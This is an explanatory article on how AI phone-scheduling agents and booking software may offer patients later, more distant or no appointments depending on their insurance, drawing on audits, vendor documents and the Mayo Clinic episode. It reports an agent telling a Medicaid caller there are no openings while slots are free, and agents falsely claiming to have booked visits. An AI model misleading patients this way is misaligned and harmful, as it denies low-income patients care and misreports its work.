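# Insurance differences in AI appointment scheduling: configured rules, vendor defaults or learned bias

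## How AI agents book appointments and where insurance enters

An AI scheduling agent is software that talks or writes to patients and books, moves or refuses appointments. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which has learned from a very large body of text to continue a conversation in plausible words. In the United States, these agents have begun to answer the phones at clinics and hospitals, which only receptionists and call-center staff used to do. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one of them. AWS's product page, *Amazon Connect Health*, lists appointment management as generally available, with live checks of the calendar and the patient's insurance. Kayser (2026) reported in November, in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, that the product can now handle routine inbound calls on its own at any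 hour.

An AI scheduling agent can make different offers to callers who differ only in the insurance they state. One caller may get a later date, a different doctor, a transfer to a person, or no appointment at all. This difference is the insurance gap. Explaining it requires some knowledge of how American clinics earn money and what the software does between the caller's first sentence and the calendar entry.

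### Insurance, networks and payer mix

Commercial insurance is private coverage, which most people who have it get through an employer. Others buy their own, many through the marketplaces, or exchanges, that the Affordable Care Act (ACA) set up. Medicare is the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, covers people with low incomes. In many states, private companies run Medicaid plans under contract, so the name on a Medicaid card may belong to a company that also sells commercial coverage. Billing offices call people without coverage self-pay because they are responsible for their own bills, though some don't pay them.

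A clinic participates in an insurance plan's network when it has a contract with the insurer for that plan. The contract sets the price of a visit and the patient's share of it. Without a contract, the plan may pay little or nothing. Participation varies by plan and often by doctor, so a clinic can accept an insurer's employer plans but decline the same insurer's Medicaid plan.

A half-hour visit for knee pain costs about the same to provide whoever pays for it, but the income from it depends on the patient's insurance. The federal government sets Medicare's prices. States set Medicaid's, which are usually lower, and commercial insurers negotiate theirs, which are usually higher. In *US hospitals brace for tougher 2027*, a November 2026 Reuters story by Santhosh and Choudhury, one analyst describes the profit margins on Medicaid patients as low, and another calls unpaid emergency care for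 the uninsured "essentially a write-off".

Payer mix means the shares of a clinic's patients or revenue that come from commercial insurance, Medicare, Medicaid and self-payment. A change in this mix can change a clinic's income even if the number of patients stays the same. In an invented example, one plan pays $180 for a visit and another pays $90. A clinic that shifts 10 of its 100 weekly visits from the second plan to the first earns $900 more a week. A hospital's emergency department must by law examine whoever arrives, but a clinic that books ahead has more control over its mix because it decides who gets which slot.

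Hospitals' payer mix has worsened in 2026. Federal subsidies that had lowered exchange premiums expired on January 1, and more than 3 million people have since dropped their plans, according to Santhosh and Choudhury. Three large chains, HCA, Tenet and Universal Health Services, had 17% to 19% less exchange business in the third quarter than a year before, and the patients who lost coverage largely became self-pay. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Almost all of HCA's Affordable Care Act patients are going uninsured*, had reported the same shift in July, with nearly all former exchange patients remaining uninsured. According to Boursorama's *HCA Healthcare : hausse des revenus trimestriels mais le bénéfice net en baisse*, HCA estimated that its changed payer mix cost it about $400 million before tax in the third quarter. Halleman (2026), in *HCA's bottom line suffers as ACA coverage losses mount*,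 put the cost for the year so far at about $950 million. Community Health Systems, another chain, lost money in the quarter, which Halleman (2026), in *CHS lowers 2026 earnings forecast on uninsured volumes, surgery snags*, attributed to newly uninsured patients and to others who put off surgery.

Tenet fared better, as joint replacements, spinal fusions and similar procedures helped it offset the pressure, according to *High-acuity strategy helped Tenet weather surgery, uninsured headwinds in Q3* (LaPointe, 2026). Some joint replacements begin with an office visit for knee pain. The consulting firm Kaufman Hall found a median operating margin of 1.1% for the year to September, with nearly half of hospitals and health systems losing money, according to TechTarget's *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge*. Providers expect the drift toward self-pay to continue, with 10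 million more people losing coverage through 2034, according to TechTarget's *Cedar goes beyond propensity to pay to bolster patient billing*. These pressures establish a motive, mainly for hospitals, to use scheduling to improve their payer mix, but they are not evidence that any clinic has done so.

### One call, step by step

A caller with knee pain might want the earliest visit with an orthopedist. AWS used nearly the same example to explain its product to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The agent confirms the caller's identity, checks the insurance, looks up the doctor's availability and books the visit. Each step involves a different piece of software, and insurance can affect the result at most of them.

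Speech recognition first turns the caller's voice into text, which every later step relies on. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a paper from the developer Hippocratic AI about its phone agent Polaris, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) argue that many apparent reasoning errors start as input errors. In one of their examples, the software mistakes the Spanish "sí" for the letter C. "Medicare" and "Medicaid" differ only in the last syllable. If the transcript swaps them, the rest of the system works with the wrong payer, and the caller may get a different offer although nobody intended a difference.

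The language model then reads the transcript together with the system prompt, standing text instructions that the caller does not see. It produces either the next thing to say or a tool call, which is a request to another program. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and the values it needs (find slots, orthopedics, Tuesday), and ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes CareConnect, a research agent with this design. OpenAI's GPT-4o runs the conversation, a separate classifier with fixed rules screens requests for safety, and tools retrieve, book, change and cancel appointments. At this stage, the system prompt may contain an instruction about insurance. The model may also react to the word "Medicaid" in a way that no one wrote into its instructions, for instance by asking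 extra questions before it searches for a date.

The software then sends the plan details to an eligibility service, which returns whether the coverage is active. In the flow described in AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*, this happens before the agent asks which days suit the patient, so the system already has the result when it starts searching for dates. The health system can turn insurance verification on or off, according to AWS's *Agent customization*, a guide for administrators, and staff handle any tasks it leaves unselected. According to AWS's setup instructions, the check runs through the health system's own function, which connects to its own eligibility vendor.

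Health systems can add conditions too. An AWS director told Healthcare Dive that a provider might want a visit booked only after the insurer approves an expensive service in advance. Plans differ in how often they require this approval, so the condition can delay members of some plans more than others even if it names no insurer. Lapsed coverage will probably stop more callers at this point from 2027. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reported that most Medicaid patients will then have to renew twice a year instead of once, and that new work-requirement paperwork will begin.

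A tool now searches for open slots. Argonaut's *Patient based Scheduling Use Cases*, part of an older technical standard for exchanging appointments with health-record systems, limits the search criteria to doctor, time, location, specialty and common visit types. These don't include insurance, and neither do the filters in CareConnect's search, which are provider and department. In designs like these, the payer can affect the search only through another field, as when software directs one plan's members to a different location. A later specification, IHE's *Find_Appointments_Operation* (2024), also accepts information about the patient and the referral, which a scheduling server could use to look up coverage.

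A rules engine, a program that applies if-then conditions, removes the open slots that a caller isn't eligible to book. The doctor may see new patients only on Thursdays or require a referral, or the health system may have set a condition on insurance. In TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, Maggie Gentry of Community Health Network, a health system with a booking agent on its website, calls scheduling "a gated process" controlled by providers, specialties and referrals. The rules can also be applied outside the health-record system. In one of Argonaut's use cases, the hospital shares them with an outside application, which keeps its own copy of the open slots and determines which ones to offer.

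A dozen slots may remain after filtering, but the agent will offer only two or three. If conventional software ranks them and passes on the top three, the language model does little more than read them out. For inbound scheduling calls in Polaris, however, Mukherjee and colleagues load large blocks of schedule availability and provider directories into the model's context, the text it reads before answering. This initial load exceeds 8,500 tokens (words or fragments of words). A model that sees the whole schedule has some choice over which date to mention first, and if the caller's insurance is in the same context, that choice could vary with it. AWS's product also lets the health system have the agent collect preferences and leave the booking to staff, in which case a person picks the date.

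Finally, the software writes the booking to the health record. The accompanying coverage entry must name the payer and the plan, according to Argonaut's *StructureDefinition-argo-coverage*, but systems may create or update it at login, at registration or after the booking. An entry first created after the booking cannot have affected which appointment was offered first, but the caller may have named the plan aloud, and staff may move the visit once they see the entry.

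### What a checking component checks

Polaris also has safeguards against mistakes in this chain. A core model holds the conversation, more than thirty supervising models handle tasks such as medications and identity, and a tool-call layer tests conditions before and after each action. For scheduling, Hippocratic AI added a checker that combines fixed rules with models. During the call, it checks that a proposed appointment exists in the scheduling system and corrects mismatches. It is mainly meant to catch cases where the agent tells a patient that it has booked a visit but has not.

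Across thousands of audited interactions, Mukherjee and colleagues report a false-booking rate of 0.49% without the checker and 0.13% with it. A second set of models reviewed the conversations afterwards and caught the remaining false bookings within minutes, soon enough for staff to phone the patient back. These are the developer's own figures. The paper's summary table also lists appointment-booking error rates of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% for the full system. Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain how these relate to the false-booking rates when they describe the checker.

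Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure the insurance gap, because the checker compares each appointment only with the calendar and not with other callers' appointments. An agent could have a false-booking rate of zero and still give every Medicaid caller a real slot two weeks later than everyone else's.

### Two callers with the same knee pain

Suppose two new patients phone the same orthopedic clinic within minutes of each other, describe the same knee pain, and ask for the earliest visit. The caller who states a commercial plan is offered a visit in 6 days, while the caller who states a Medicaid plan is offered one in 21 days, an insurance gap of 15 days.

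The difference in what the two callers were offered may have any of three causes, which sound alike over the phone. The first is a configured rule, an instruction about insurance that the health system chose and had its staff or vendor put into the scheduling system, such as one that holds early slots for commercially insured patients. The second is a vendor default, which is a setting, template, prompt or scoring formula that the vendor supplied and that applies unless the customer changes it. If a default formula ranks callers by expected payment, the clinic may be using it without anyone there having looked at it. The third is learned behavior, a response to insurance that comes from a model's training and that no one wrote as a rule. For example, the search may have returned the same slots for both callers, and the language model may have offered the second caller a later date first.

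The delay may also have an innocent explanation, which is that the clinic has no contract with the second caller's plan. The visit in 6 days could then leave her with a bill that the plan will not pay, and the opening in 21 days may be the first with a participating doctor at a sister clinic. In that case, an insurance rule configured by the health system caused the delay, but the rule follows from the contracts, and deleting it would not help her.

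This explanation needs checking each time, because lists of participating doctors are often wrong. *Best Practices for Medicaid Secret Shopper Survey Implementation* (Machledt and Yiu, 2025), a guide from the National Health Law Program, describes persistent errors in provider directories and "ghost networks", whose listed doctors are not actually available to the plan's members. An agent using an outdated list could delay a caller whose plan the clinic accepts.

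### Evidence from deployed agents

There is little public evidence on which of these explanations holds in practice. Web and preprint searches in November 2026 found no published field audit comparing the appointments a deployed AI scheduling agent offered to callers with different insurance. The searches did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical journals, so they may have missed such an audit.

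Human schedulers have a longer record than AI agents. Machledt and Yiu cite numerous secret-shopper studies, in which researchers posed as patients and found that Medicaid enrollees often had trouble booking, particularly with specialists. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 1 in 3 enrollees reported that an in-network provider they needed had no available appointments. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI agents. An agent might follow the same rules as the receptionists, and more strictly than a receptionist who makes exceptions, or it might equally run without those rules.

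Vendors publish results about speed. AWS told Kayser that its product had cut about a minute from calls averaging four minutes at UC San Diego Health and had reduced abandoned calls there by 30%. Temple Health in Philadelphia reported that the agent had verified patients' identities, a step that comes before any booking, on thousands of calls a week since June. Neither set of results separates callers by insurance.

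## Insurance rules set by the health system

Under the strictest configured rule, the clinic lists a plan as not accepted, and the agent turns away every caller who names it. Other rules are milder, and callers may not recognize them as rules. A clinic can cap the number of new Medicaid patients that it, or one of its doctors, will see in a week. It can reserve certain slots, usually early ones, for commercially insured patients. If it keeps a waitlist, it can rank patients by payer, so that a canceled slot goes first to someone with commercial coverage, however long the others have waited. A health system with several sites can send members of some plans to a single site. It can also attach a condition to the booking, such as a deposit from self-pay callers or a referral letter that callers with other coverage don't need.

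Some of these rules don't change the appointment date. *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access* (Kreuzenbeck and Angerer, 2026) describes an American audit of online primary care booking in which Medicaid patients found appointments as early as privately insured patients did, but with doctors farther away. Comparing only dates would miss that difference, and would also miss callers who can't book because they can't pay a deposit.

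### A cap run on ten slots

Suppose an orthopedic clinic has ten slots for new patients next week, at 9:00 and 2:00 each day. It has opened two of them to Medicaid, Tuesday at 2:00 and Thursday at 9:00. Commercial callers may take any of the ten. The rules engine could apply this cap with a few lines:

```
for each free slot next week, earliest first:
    if the caller has Medicaid and the slot is not open to Medicaid:
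        go on to the next slot
    offer this slot and stop
if no slot was offered:
    report "no openings next week"
```

What a caller gets depends on which slots other patients have already booked.

| Slots already booked | Offer to a commercial caller | Offer to a Medicaid caller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Monday 9:00 | Tuesday 2:00 |
| The three earliest | Tuesday 2:00 | Tuesday 2:00 |
| Tuesday 2:00 and Thursday 9:00 | Monday 9:00 | No openings |
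| The seven earliest | Thursday 2:00 | No openings |

When the calendar is empty, the Medicaid caller waits a day longer than the other caller. Once three patients have taken the earliest slots, both callers get Tuesday at 2:00, so the gap disappears even though the rule hasn't changed. If Medicaid patients have booked the two slots open to them, the next Medicaid caller gets no appointment, even though eight other slots are free.

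In the last row, seven commercial callers have each taken the earliest open slot, using up both of the slots that a Medicaid caller could have had. The clinic now turns Medicaid callers away even though it has booked no Medicaid patients. The rule limits Medicaid patients to two slots in ten but doesn't reserve those two for them. To reserve them, a clinic would need a second rule that keeps commercial callers out of those slots.

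The language model does not apply the insurance rule. It receives an empty list from the rules engine and tells the caller that the clinic has no openings next week. That is untrue, but nothing in the model's context would reveal the error. A tester who phoned on different days could find that waits differed between insurance types by a day, a week or more, or not at all, even though the rule stayed the same.

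### How a binder becomes a rule

An orthopedic practice in Palm Beach kept its scheduling rules in binders and spreadsheets until an AI agent took over its phones. An account from the practice in Becker's ASC Review describes 18 physicians, each with their own preferences, subspecialties, visit types and "insurance constraints". One surgeon might see only left-sided knee pain, and another would refuse certain spine cases. Schedulers consulted the binders and spreadsheets during each call to decide where and when to send the patient. The vendor, Assort Health, then built the preferences into its agent. According to the account, the agent correctly routed 1,700 new-patient calls in one January without passing them to the front office.

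The writer, who is pleased with the product, never explains what the insurance constraints were. They may just be a list of the plans each physician has a contract with. The account does show how an insurance rule can get into an agent. Someone collects what the schedulers know, and the vendor encodes it. Assort Health advertises this service, and its sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, *How Agentic AI Is Ending Hold Music and Reinventing Patient Access*, lists "insurance routing" among the workflows its tools automate.

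Some entries in such a binder record a written policy, while others record a habit. Managers might have decided, for example, that the clinic would take ten new Medicaid patients a month, and recorded the decision in a memo. A habit might have begun when a surgeon asked a scheduler to keep Medicaid patients off her Monday list. The scheduler made a note, and colleagues followed it for years without any manager approving it. Once the vendor has encoded both entries, they look the same.

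An entry may also remain after the reason for it has ended. For example, a clinic might lose its contract with a Medicaid plan, tell its schedulers to refuse the plan's members, and regain the contract two years later. A receptionist who hears the news will stop refusing them, but the software will continue until someone deletes the entry, and the people who remember why it was added may have left.

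Staff can't always tell which kind of rule they are following. Faiz, Blegen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontline perspectives on barriers to care for patients with California Medicaid*, interviewed 19 clinicians and administrators at a large academic medical center, mainly in Los Angeles County. The interviewees didn't know whether limits on patients with Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, came from official policy, doctors' own preferences or Medi-Cal itself. One administrator described "certain days doctors are taking Medi-Cal and certain doctors that don't". That office once spent almost a month finding out who would see a patient. Contracts varied so much between plans that staff struggled to keep up with them, and outdated rules can stay in place as a result.

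The interviews can't show how common such confusion is, because they cover only one health system and colleagues referred the participants to the researchers. But the interviews suggest that a vendor who asks staff for "the rules" may get a mixture of policy, preference and guesswork, which an AI agent would then apply to every call.

### Insurance gaps among human schedulers

Differences in access by insurance were common long before clinics had AI agents. *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance* (Bisgaier and Rhodes, 2011) describes an early audit of clinics in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Research assistants phoned each clinic twice, posing as mothers of children with common health conditions in eight specialties. They reported private insurance on one call and Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program, a related public program,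 on the other. The audit covered 273 practices, according to Penn Medicine, the academic medical center where Rhodes worked.

Contemporary Pediatrics reported that the clinics refused an appointment to 66% of the callers with public coverage and 11% of those with private coverage. Among clinics that gave both callers a date, the average wait was 42 days with public coverage and 20 days with private. The disparity held in every specialty, and Bisgaier and Rhodes attributed it to providers' refusal of public insurance, in a passage that McCanne reproduced. The calls date from 2010, before most of the ACA took effect, and cover a single urban county.

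*Access to Dermatological Appointments Based on Insurance Types in Hawaiʻi*, a more recent study, found the same division between refusal and delay. Of the 41 practices taking new patients, 39 accepted private insurance and 38 accepted Medicare, but only 14 accepted Medicaid. The mean wait for the next available practitioner was 46.7 days with Medicaid and 37.9 with private insurance, a difference that could easily be chance with so few practices. Most of the gap was therefore in whether patients could get an appointment at all, so a study that compared only waiting times would have understated it.

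In women's health, the gap seems to depend on how specialized the doctor is. Healio's *New patient wait times in women's health 44% longer with Medicaid* (2023) describes a national secret-shopper study in which new Medicaid patients waited 44% longer than commercially insured ones. The study's lead researcher called for better access to subspecialty care. Mandell, Avila and colleagues found little difference for general obstetrician-gynecologists in *Assessment of Gynecologic Emergency Triage and Appointment Wait Times* (2025). Their callers phoned 557 offices across the country in July 2024, claiming Blue Cross coverage in one call and Medicaid in the other. Of the 371 physicians who met the study's criteria, all accepted Blue Cross and 342 (92%) accepted Medicaid, although the abstract gives the Medicaid figure as 75.2%.

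After adjusting for the physician and the type of practice, Mandell and colleagues found no independent effect of insurance on waiting time. When the medical scenarios were examined separately, callers with Medicaid waited longer if they described an abscess, a median of 6.6 business days compared with 4.8, but slightly less in the other three scenarios. The study also excluded offices that required a referral or medical records before scheduling, although those requirements can themselves keep patients from getting appointments.

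Barber, Moorhead and colleagues (2026) studied such demands directly in *Weighed Down by Paperwork*. Their callers phoned 35 weight-loss surgery centers in North and South Carolina in the summer of 2025 and reached 24. The median wait was 20 days and did not differ by insurance. Barber and colleagues concluded that the main obstacles were wrong phone numbers, repeated calls and steps such as a seminar or a referral. They report that 94.3% of the centers they reached accepted Medicaid, but no whole number out of 24 gives that percentage. It would fit 33 of 35, so the denominator may be wrong.

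A clinic may also appear to accept Medicaid without seeing Medicaid patients. Researchers phoned psychiatric clinicians listed in Medicaid plans' networks in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Phoenix. Only 18% were reachable, accepted Medicaid and offered an appointment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Few Psychiatrists Listed as Accepting Medicaid Have Appointments Available*. There is no comparison figure for private insurance, so the low rate may partly reflect a general shortage of psychiatrists. A *Health Affairs* study covered by Patient Care Online (2026) found that more than a quarter of the physicians enrolled in Medicaid treated no Medicaid patients in 2021, counting only outpatient claims. Some Medicaid patients may have seen a nurse practitioner instead.

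Records of real patients show the same pattern as most of the test calls, although they reflect the patient's behavior as well as the clinic's. *Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* covers 247,187 referrals, of which 69.2% led to a scheduled appointment. With age, income, illness and other factors held equal, the odds of a scheduled appointment were 20% lower for Medicaid patients than for commercially insured ones. If 70% of commercial referrals were scheduled, for instance, about 65% of Medicaid referrals would be. Some referrals may have gone unscheduled because the patient never called back.

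### What software did in Berlin

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer found an insurance gap in the appointment slots shown on Doctolib, a booking platform used in Germany. Most people there have statutory insurance, while about 11% have private insurance, which generally pays doctors more. Patients on Doctolib choose their insurance type and then see the dates open to them. The platform is conventional software with no AI agent, but the practice's slots are already divided by insurance when patients see them.

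Early in 2025, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer looked up the first available date for patients with statutory and private insurance at 492 listings for specialists in Berlin. The average wait was 50.4 days with statutory insurance and 22.6 with private. For orthopedists, it was 36.2 days with statutory insurance and 11.2 with private. Private patients could get an earlier date at 283 listings and statutory patients at 37, while the remaining 172 offered both groups the same date.

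Listings that favored private patients had average waits of 12.1 days for those patients and 61.9 days for statutory patients. Listings that offered both groups the same date had an average wait of 37.6 days. One would expect this pattern if reserving slots moved the delay from one group to the other. But this compares different practices, and busier ones may have more reason to reserve slots.

The overall gap of about 28 days is also larger than the 7 to 15 days that Kreuzenbeck and Angerer cite from German telephone studies. They suggest that digital tools may make it easier for practices to divide their calendars. Practices that already favored private patients may also have been more eager to join the platform. The study design can't distinguish these explanations, or rule out differences in demand or in the expected length of a visit.

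### The Mayo Clinic episode

Health systems seldom announce that they prefer some payers to others, but the Mayo Clinic, a large nonprofit system in Minnesota, did so in a videotaped speech to staff in late 2016. Its chief executive, John Noseworthy, asked them to "prioritize" commercially insured patients over those with Medicaid or Medicare when their conditions were equal. The Star Tribune made the speech public the following March in *Mayo to give preference to privately insured patients over Medicaid patients* (2017).

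Noseworthy's reason was financial. He said a recent 3.7% surge in Medicaid patients was a "tipping point", and that without more commercial patients Mayo would lack the income to pay staff and pensions. He wanted to shift the balance by a couple of percentage points. Mayo's unreimbursed Medicaid costs had risen from $321 million in 2012 to $548 million in 2016, though it still had an income of $475 million that year. Noseworthy also said Mayo would take patients with any insurance when they needed expertise they couldn't find elsewhere.

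After the report, Mayo said that the preference applied to patients who might get comparable care elsewhere and that medical need remained the primary factor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Mayo Clinic to cherry-pick patients with commercial insurance*. In a statement carried by CBS News, Noseworthy said he regretted the word "prioritized". A spokeswoman said Mayo scheduled Minnesota Medicaid patients the same way as commercially insured ones and would continue to do so.

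Minnesota's Department of Human Services, which runs the state's Medicaid program, opened a review of possible civil-rights violations and of its contracts with Mayo, and sent the clinic 14 questions. Mayo replied on March 28 that its practices had not changed, according to *Mayo responds to state over patient priority comments* in Becker's Hospital Review. In that reply, Mayo promised equal access for Minnesota's Medicaid patients, but not for Medicare patients or those on other states' Medicaid. On April 14, an assistant commissioner wrote that Mayo had yet to take "a strong, clear position on the equal treatment of patients on Medicaid", according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare reported that the state wanted Mayo to say it did not intend to put commercially insured patients ahead of those with Medicare or Medicaid. A search in November 2026 found no published outcome of the review.

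The episode shows what a chief executive asked for, but not that any scheduler's screen changed. Mayo's officials told the Star Tribune that the preference would rarely matter, because two equivalent patients with different insurance would seldom arrive at once. That may be true for a receptionist choosing between two requests, but software that reserves a slot for commercial patients withholds it from Medicaid callers even if no commercial patient asks for it. Allan Baumgarten, a health analyst, described to the newspaper a hypothetical scheduler who gives the first kidney-specialist opening to the well-insured patient and tells the Medicaid patient to wait four months instead of two. For an agent to do this, someone would have to turn "a couple of percentage points" into an exact number of slots.

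### The financial case and its limits

Clinics have a financial reason for such rules. Medicaid pays roughly 50 to 85 cents per dollar of the cost of care, according to the Star Tribune. Ronald Kleinman, physician-in-chief of MassGeneral Hospital for Children, told The Hospitalist that private practices also face onerous paperwork and often wait 6 to 12 months for payment from public plans. A clinic that can't cover these shortfalls with income from commercial insurance may have to cut services for all patients, including those on Medicaid.

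Insurers can also refuse to pay for a visit. Faiz and colleagues explain that all members of private companies' Medi-Cal plans need authorization before they see a specialist, and that some insurers decline referrals after the clinic has begun to arrange the visit. One administrator said that at least once a week, patients arrive for their appointments and learn that their insurance has not cleared them. Waiting for authorization before booking would spare some of them a wasted trip.

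If low fees cause clinics to turn Medicaid patients away, higher fees should lead clinics to accept more of them. Polsky and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Appointment Availability after Increases in Medicaid Payments for Primary Care*, which studied the ACA's temporary increase of Medicaid primary care fees to Medicare's level. Secret shoppers phoned practices in ten states before and after the increase. Medicaid callers got appointments more often afterward, and the improvement tended to be greater in states where fees had risen more. Availability for privately insured callers showed no such relation to the fee changes.

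The result supports the financial explanation, at least for primary care, but fees are probably not the only cause. Researchers repeated the ten-state calls in 2016, after the federal money for the fee increase had ended. Medicaid callers still got appointments more often than in 2012–13, while availability for privately insured callers had held steady, according to AJMC's *Primary Care Appointment Availability Increased for New Medicaid Patients Under ACA*. Some states may have kept their fees up, and other parts of the ACA were also affecting clinics at the time.

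The financial case also depends on who would otherwise take the slot. If a commercially insured patient is waiting for it, seeing a Medicaid patient instead costs the clinic the difference between the two fees. If nobody else wants it, the clinic still owes rent and salaries, and a Medicaid fee is better than none. In the ten-slot example, the clinic turns the Medicaid caller away with eight slots open, some of which may stay empty all week. A clinic that cared only about income would release unfilled slots to everyone a day or two ahead, so a cap without a release date is hard to defend even on financial grounds. On Mayo's complaint, Baumgarten similarly noted that many of the new Medicaid patients had previously been uninsured, and that a low payment is better than almost none.

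A cap saves health systems as a group less than it seems to, because the patients one clinic declines have to get care elsewhere. In 2015, state public programs accounted for 22% of charges at Mayo's Rochester hospital and 46% at Hennepin County Medical Center, a public hospital in Minneapolis that treats many low-income patients. If schedulers had applied Mayo's rule, it would have protected Mayo's payer mix partly at the expense of hospitals like Hennepin. Hennepin's vice president of finance told the Star Tribune that his hospital had not considered anything similar.

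The strongest objection to these rules is that a later appointment can mean a longer illness, and the patients they delay have low incomes and can seldom pay for a visit elsewhere. *Insurance Payor Status and Outcomes in Pediatric Sports-Related Injuries*, a review of earlier research, includes one study in which publicly insured patients waited an average of 466 days from injury to their first clinic visit, compared with 77 days for privately insured patients. These waits include time before anyone phoned a clinic, so scheduling rules can explain only part of the difference. There is also a legal objection when the patients are children. According to the introduction to Rhodes and Bisgaier (2011), *Limitations in Access to Dental and Medical Specialty Care*, federal law requires that publicly insured children have access to covered services equivalent to that of privately insured children.

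## Vendor defaults and scheduling optimizers

A clinic that has never set a rule about insurance can still have an insurance gap, because the vendor of an AI scheduling agent chooses many of its settings in advance. These vendor defaults determine which questions the agent asks, what it does when a lookup fails, and how it ranks patients for a free slot. A clinic can change them only if it knows about them.

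The best-documented example is no-show overbooking, in which software double-books patients it expects to miss their visits. Vendors' own documents show that they sell the other defaults, which could delay patients with a particular kind of insurance, but there is no published case of this happening.

### Templates and standard questions

Vendors reuse work from one customer to the next. Assort Health, which automated the Palm Beach practice's phones, advertises 62,000 care protocols and 1.6 million decision pathways across more than 22 specialties in *What Is Patient Access Automation?* (2026). It combines its own data with each practice's to build that practice's workflows.

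A vendor's default template saves a clinic from writing hundreds of rules. It could also narrow an insurance gap if a neutral template replaces a receptionist's habit of putting Medicaid patients last. But a template can also carry one customer's rule to another. For example, a vendor might develop its orthopedic template with a practice whose state Medicaid plans require a referral letter, then install it in a state where the plans don't. Medicaid callers at the second practice would then need a letter before they could book, while commercial callers could book at once, even though nobody at that practice asked for the difference.

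Staff might catch the rule in a review, but they would have little time. Assort Health gives five to six weeks as its typical time to go live. Prosper AI promises three weeks in *Scheduling for Healthcare* (2026), including two for configuration and connecting to the clinic's records. A practice that used only 1% of Assort Health's pathways would have 16,000 to check, which would take more than a full working week at ten seconds each. A text search for "Medicaid" would be faster but would miss a rule that acts through another field, such as location.

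The order of the questions is also a default. The AWS call flow checks coverage before asking which days suit the patient, and Assort Health likewise wants payer requirements cleared "before the calendar opens". This order helps avoid visits that the plan won't pay for, but a caller who has just changed plans or doesn't have her card at hand may hang up before hearing any available dates. If the agent asked about her medical problem first and her insurance last, she would at least hear which appointments were open.

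### When a coverage check fails

When an insurance eligibility service doesn't respond, the scheduling software needs a fallback. It might book the visit anyway and leave staff to verify coverage later, in which case callers get the same date regardless of insurance. It might transfer the caller to a person, which works during office hours but probably not at night. It might also add the caller to a list for staff to phone back, or treat the caller as self-pay and ask for a deposit. A careless default could treat the missing response as proof that the caller has no coverage.

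A fallback can produce a gap in waiting times between insurance groups even if its rules don't refer to any payer. Suppose the agent's software waits five seconds for a reply when it checks coverage. Commercial insurers usually reply in two seconds, but the state's Medicaid system takes seven at busy times. The software puts callers whose coverage it can't verify on a callback list, and other patients take the earliest slots before staff call back. If the check fails for 10% of Medicaid callers and 2% of commercial callers, and a callback delays an appointment by three days, the average gap is only about a quarter of a day. But each caller on the list waits three days longer, and Medicaid callers are five times as likely to be on it.

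Prosper AI claims to run about 80% of benefits checks through direct connections to insurers' systems and to phone the insurer for the other 20%. Phoning is better than abandoning the check, but Prosper AI doesn't say which plans make up the 20%, or what its agent offers the patient if the insurer doesn't answer. If those plans are mostly Medicaid, the phone step could make their members wait longer, even though the vendor added it to help them.

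### Formulas that rank patients

When a patient cancels, software may offer the slot to whoever scores highest on the waitlist. A vendor's formula might give points for urgency, time already waited, and expected income (the fee multiplied by the chance that the patient attends). A commercially insured patient with a $180 fee and a 90% chance of attending would bring in an expected $162, compared with $72 for a Medicaid patient with a $90 fee and an 80% chance. Removing the fee would narrow the gap to 90% versus 80%, but the commercially insured patient would still score higher on this measure. A default formula that includes the fee is hypothetical, but vendors do sell attendance predictions.

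A formula can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing. NIHCM's *How Algorithms Can Exacerbate Racial Disparities* (2019) summarizes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, not for appointments. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to estimate need. Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same level of cost, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. According to NEJM Journal Watch, its inputs included insurance type but not race, and many American health systems use proprietary algorithms to find high-risk patients. When a vendor sells the same formula to many health systems, its choice of measure affects patients at all of them.

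### How no-show overbooking works

Missed visits are expensive, and UCSF Health in San Francisco loses about 250,000 appointment slots a year, Sara Murray, its associate chief medical information officer, said at an event covered by HealthLeaders. Clinics respond by booking more patients than they can serve at once. Simulations reviewed in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favored policies that predict each patient's attendance over policies that overbook every session by the same percentage.

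Such a system has two parts. A prediction model, trained on past appointments, estimates the chance that each patient will come. An optimizer then searches for the schedule with the lowest cost:

*schedule cost = w₁ × patients' waiting time + w₂ × doctor's idle time + w₃ × doctor's overtime*

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of lost time matters. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. The optimizer puts patient A in the first slot, D and E together in the second, C in the third and B in the last. C, D and E are the patients predicted to be least likely to come.

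An example with invented probabilities shows who bears the risk. D and E each have a 50% chance of coming, C has 60%, and A and B each have 90%. D and E both come a quarter of the time, in which case one of them waits half an hour and C, if present, also starts half an hour late. Averaged over the visits they attend, C, D and E each wait 7.5 minutes. B waits only if C, D and E all come, which averages 4.5 minutes, and A never waits. If the optimizer had double-booked A and B instead, both would have come 81% of the time, so the first schedule is plainly better for the clinic as a whole.

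In Shanklin and colleagues' example, C, D and E are Black and the other two patients are not. The optimizer uses the patients' attendance estimates without being told their race. These estimates still differ by race because Black patients in the United States have, on average, lower incomes and have missed more appointments. Trouble with transport, childcare or time off work can cause a missed visit. Shanklin and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which patients who have had bad experiences become less willing to seek care. If they then miss more visits, the model will double-book them more often.

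### Samorani and colleagues' study

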